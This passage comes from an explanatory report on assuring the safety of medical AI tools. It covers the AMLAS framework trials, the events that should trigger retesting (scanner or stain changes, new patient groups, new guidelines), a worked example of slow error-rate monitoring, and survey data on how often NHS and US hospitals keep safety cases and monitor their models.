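| 5. Verification | Tested the model on data | Separate data were hard to get, and AMLAS did not explicitly require checks for unfairness |
| 6. Deployment | Planned how to fit the model into care | AMLAS had little on monitoring or later changes, and no explicit role for the hospital |

The mammogram company runs its model at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary, while Paige uses the same fixed model everywhere. Recalibration can adapt a model to local patients and machines, but each site may then have a slightly different model that needs its own verification.

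The other company warned that engineers could see safety as "additional work that takes them away from their core role". Workshop participants also asked for software to fill in most of the logs. That would save time, but software can record only that a developer changed a threshold, and a later reviewer also needs to know why.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if manufacturers also have guidance specific to the field. Their three hours of workshops with each of the two companies provided evidence that manufacturers find the method acceptable, but not that it makes their products safer. Staff from both companies and one of the creators of AMLAS co-wrote the paper.

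The NHS supplement, last edited in February 2023, filled some of the gaps. It tells manufacturers to write a requirement for data drift, which is a growing difference between the training data and the patients the model is used on, and to agree with the hospital on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes. The University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)* describes later work on guidance for hospitals and a case study that the team was still finalising. There seems to be no published comparison of medical products developed with and without AMLAS.

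### Events that should reopen a requirement

Some changes call mainly for new verification, because the requirement is still right but the model may no longer meet it. Others call for new validation, because the requirement itself may be out of date.

| Event | What to test | What to ask clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Repeat every test on the new version | Does it produce anything new, such as a tissue map, that could mislead? |
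| New scanner or stain | Compare results for the same tissue with the old and new equipment | Can they still check the tool's answer on these images? |
| New patient group | Test that group separately | Would the same error do more harm to these patients? |
| Near miss | Rerun the case with the saved input | Did the hazard log include it, with the right rating? |
| New guideline | Test the model against the new limit | Should the requirement change? |
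| Staff rely on the tool more | Plant a few known errors in a simulation | Can the safety case still count on their check? |

An update needs these checks even if the manufacturer and the FDA agreed on it in advance. For near misses, much of the evidence can come from failure review meetings. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend retesting in proportion to the change. This is sensible, because a hospital that had to repeat every test after each small software fix might put off installing fixes.

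A new grading guideline can make a requirement obsolete. For example, Gleason scores of 3+4 and 4+3 for prostate cancer both add up to 7, but a system that specialists proposed in 2013 puts them in different groups because 4+3 cancers are more aggressive. If the requirement is only that an AI tool match the pathologist's total, the tool could confuse the two scores and still pass, even though the error now affects the reported grade.

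Some triggers are easy to overlook. Jia and colleagues cite research in which differences in staining affected a prostate model more than differences between scanners did, so a hospital that retested only after buying a scanner could miss a more important change in staining. Hawkins and colleagues note that predictions of death among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 depended heavily on each hospital's admission criteria. Even with the same software, a busy hospital that admits only the sickest patients has in effect introduced a new patient group.

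Hospitals could simply watch the error rate instead, but this can be slow. Suppose a tool misses an average of one cancerous slide a month, and a new scanner raises this to two. Staff investigate any month with at least four misses. If μ is the average number of misses and they occur independently, the chance of an investigation in a given month is:

P = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6)

Before the change, P is about 2%, so false alarms are rare. Afterwards, P is only about 14%, so staff would wait an average of seven months for the first investigation. Testing the scanner before staff use it on patients would avoid most of that delay. Monitoring is still necessary for changes nobody notices, such as a gradual shift in who comes to the hospital.

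Ordinary variation in a model's performance makes it hard to choose the level that should trigger an alarm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off, perhaps only because of ordinary variation.

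### Whether hospitals do this

English standards already require manufacturers to reassess risks after product changes and reported incidents, and hospitals to consider the risks of updates. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 to find out how many of their digital tools had the required safety cases.

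The replies covered 14,747 tools, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it. Among tools with safety data, 17.3% had safety case reports from both the manufacturer and the organisation using the tool, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Only 13 organisations had both reports for every tool.

These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and count safety cases whether or not anyone revises them, so the share of tools with an up-to-date safety case is probably even lower. The counts are also rough. Three NHS trusts reported only three digital tools each, probably because they interpreted the question more narrowly than others did.

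Understaffing is part of the explanation. A follow-up analysis published in August 2026, reported by BMJ Group, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time Clinical Safety Officers on average. Oskrochi and colleagues had found an average of 107 tools per trust, which works out at about 82 per full-time officer. With 220 working days a year, an officer would have less than three days a year for each tool, including new ones that need a full analysis. The actual time may be even shorter, because many officers have other duties. The researchers also blame poor understanding of the standards and weak oversight, and want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, to enforce the standards. Participants in NHS England's focus groups also wanted better monitoring after deployment and clearer consequences for breaking the rules.

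American hospitals report more checking. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives a lower figure for monitoring in 2024, 58.1%. The difference may come from how hospitals are counted, since some studies, such as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, count a hospital only if it monitors most or all of its predictive models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 hospitals in which 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more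 often than rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas, so models could be checked least at the hospitals whose patients may be worst represented in the training data.

All the American figures come from hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could count one look at a supplier's dashboard as monitoring. The figures also don't show whether a poor result led anyone to change a requirement. A future survey could ask hospitals when each model's hazard log last changed and what event prompted the change.
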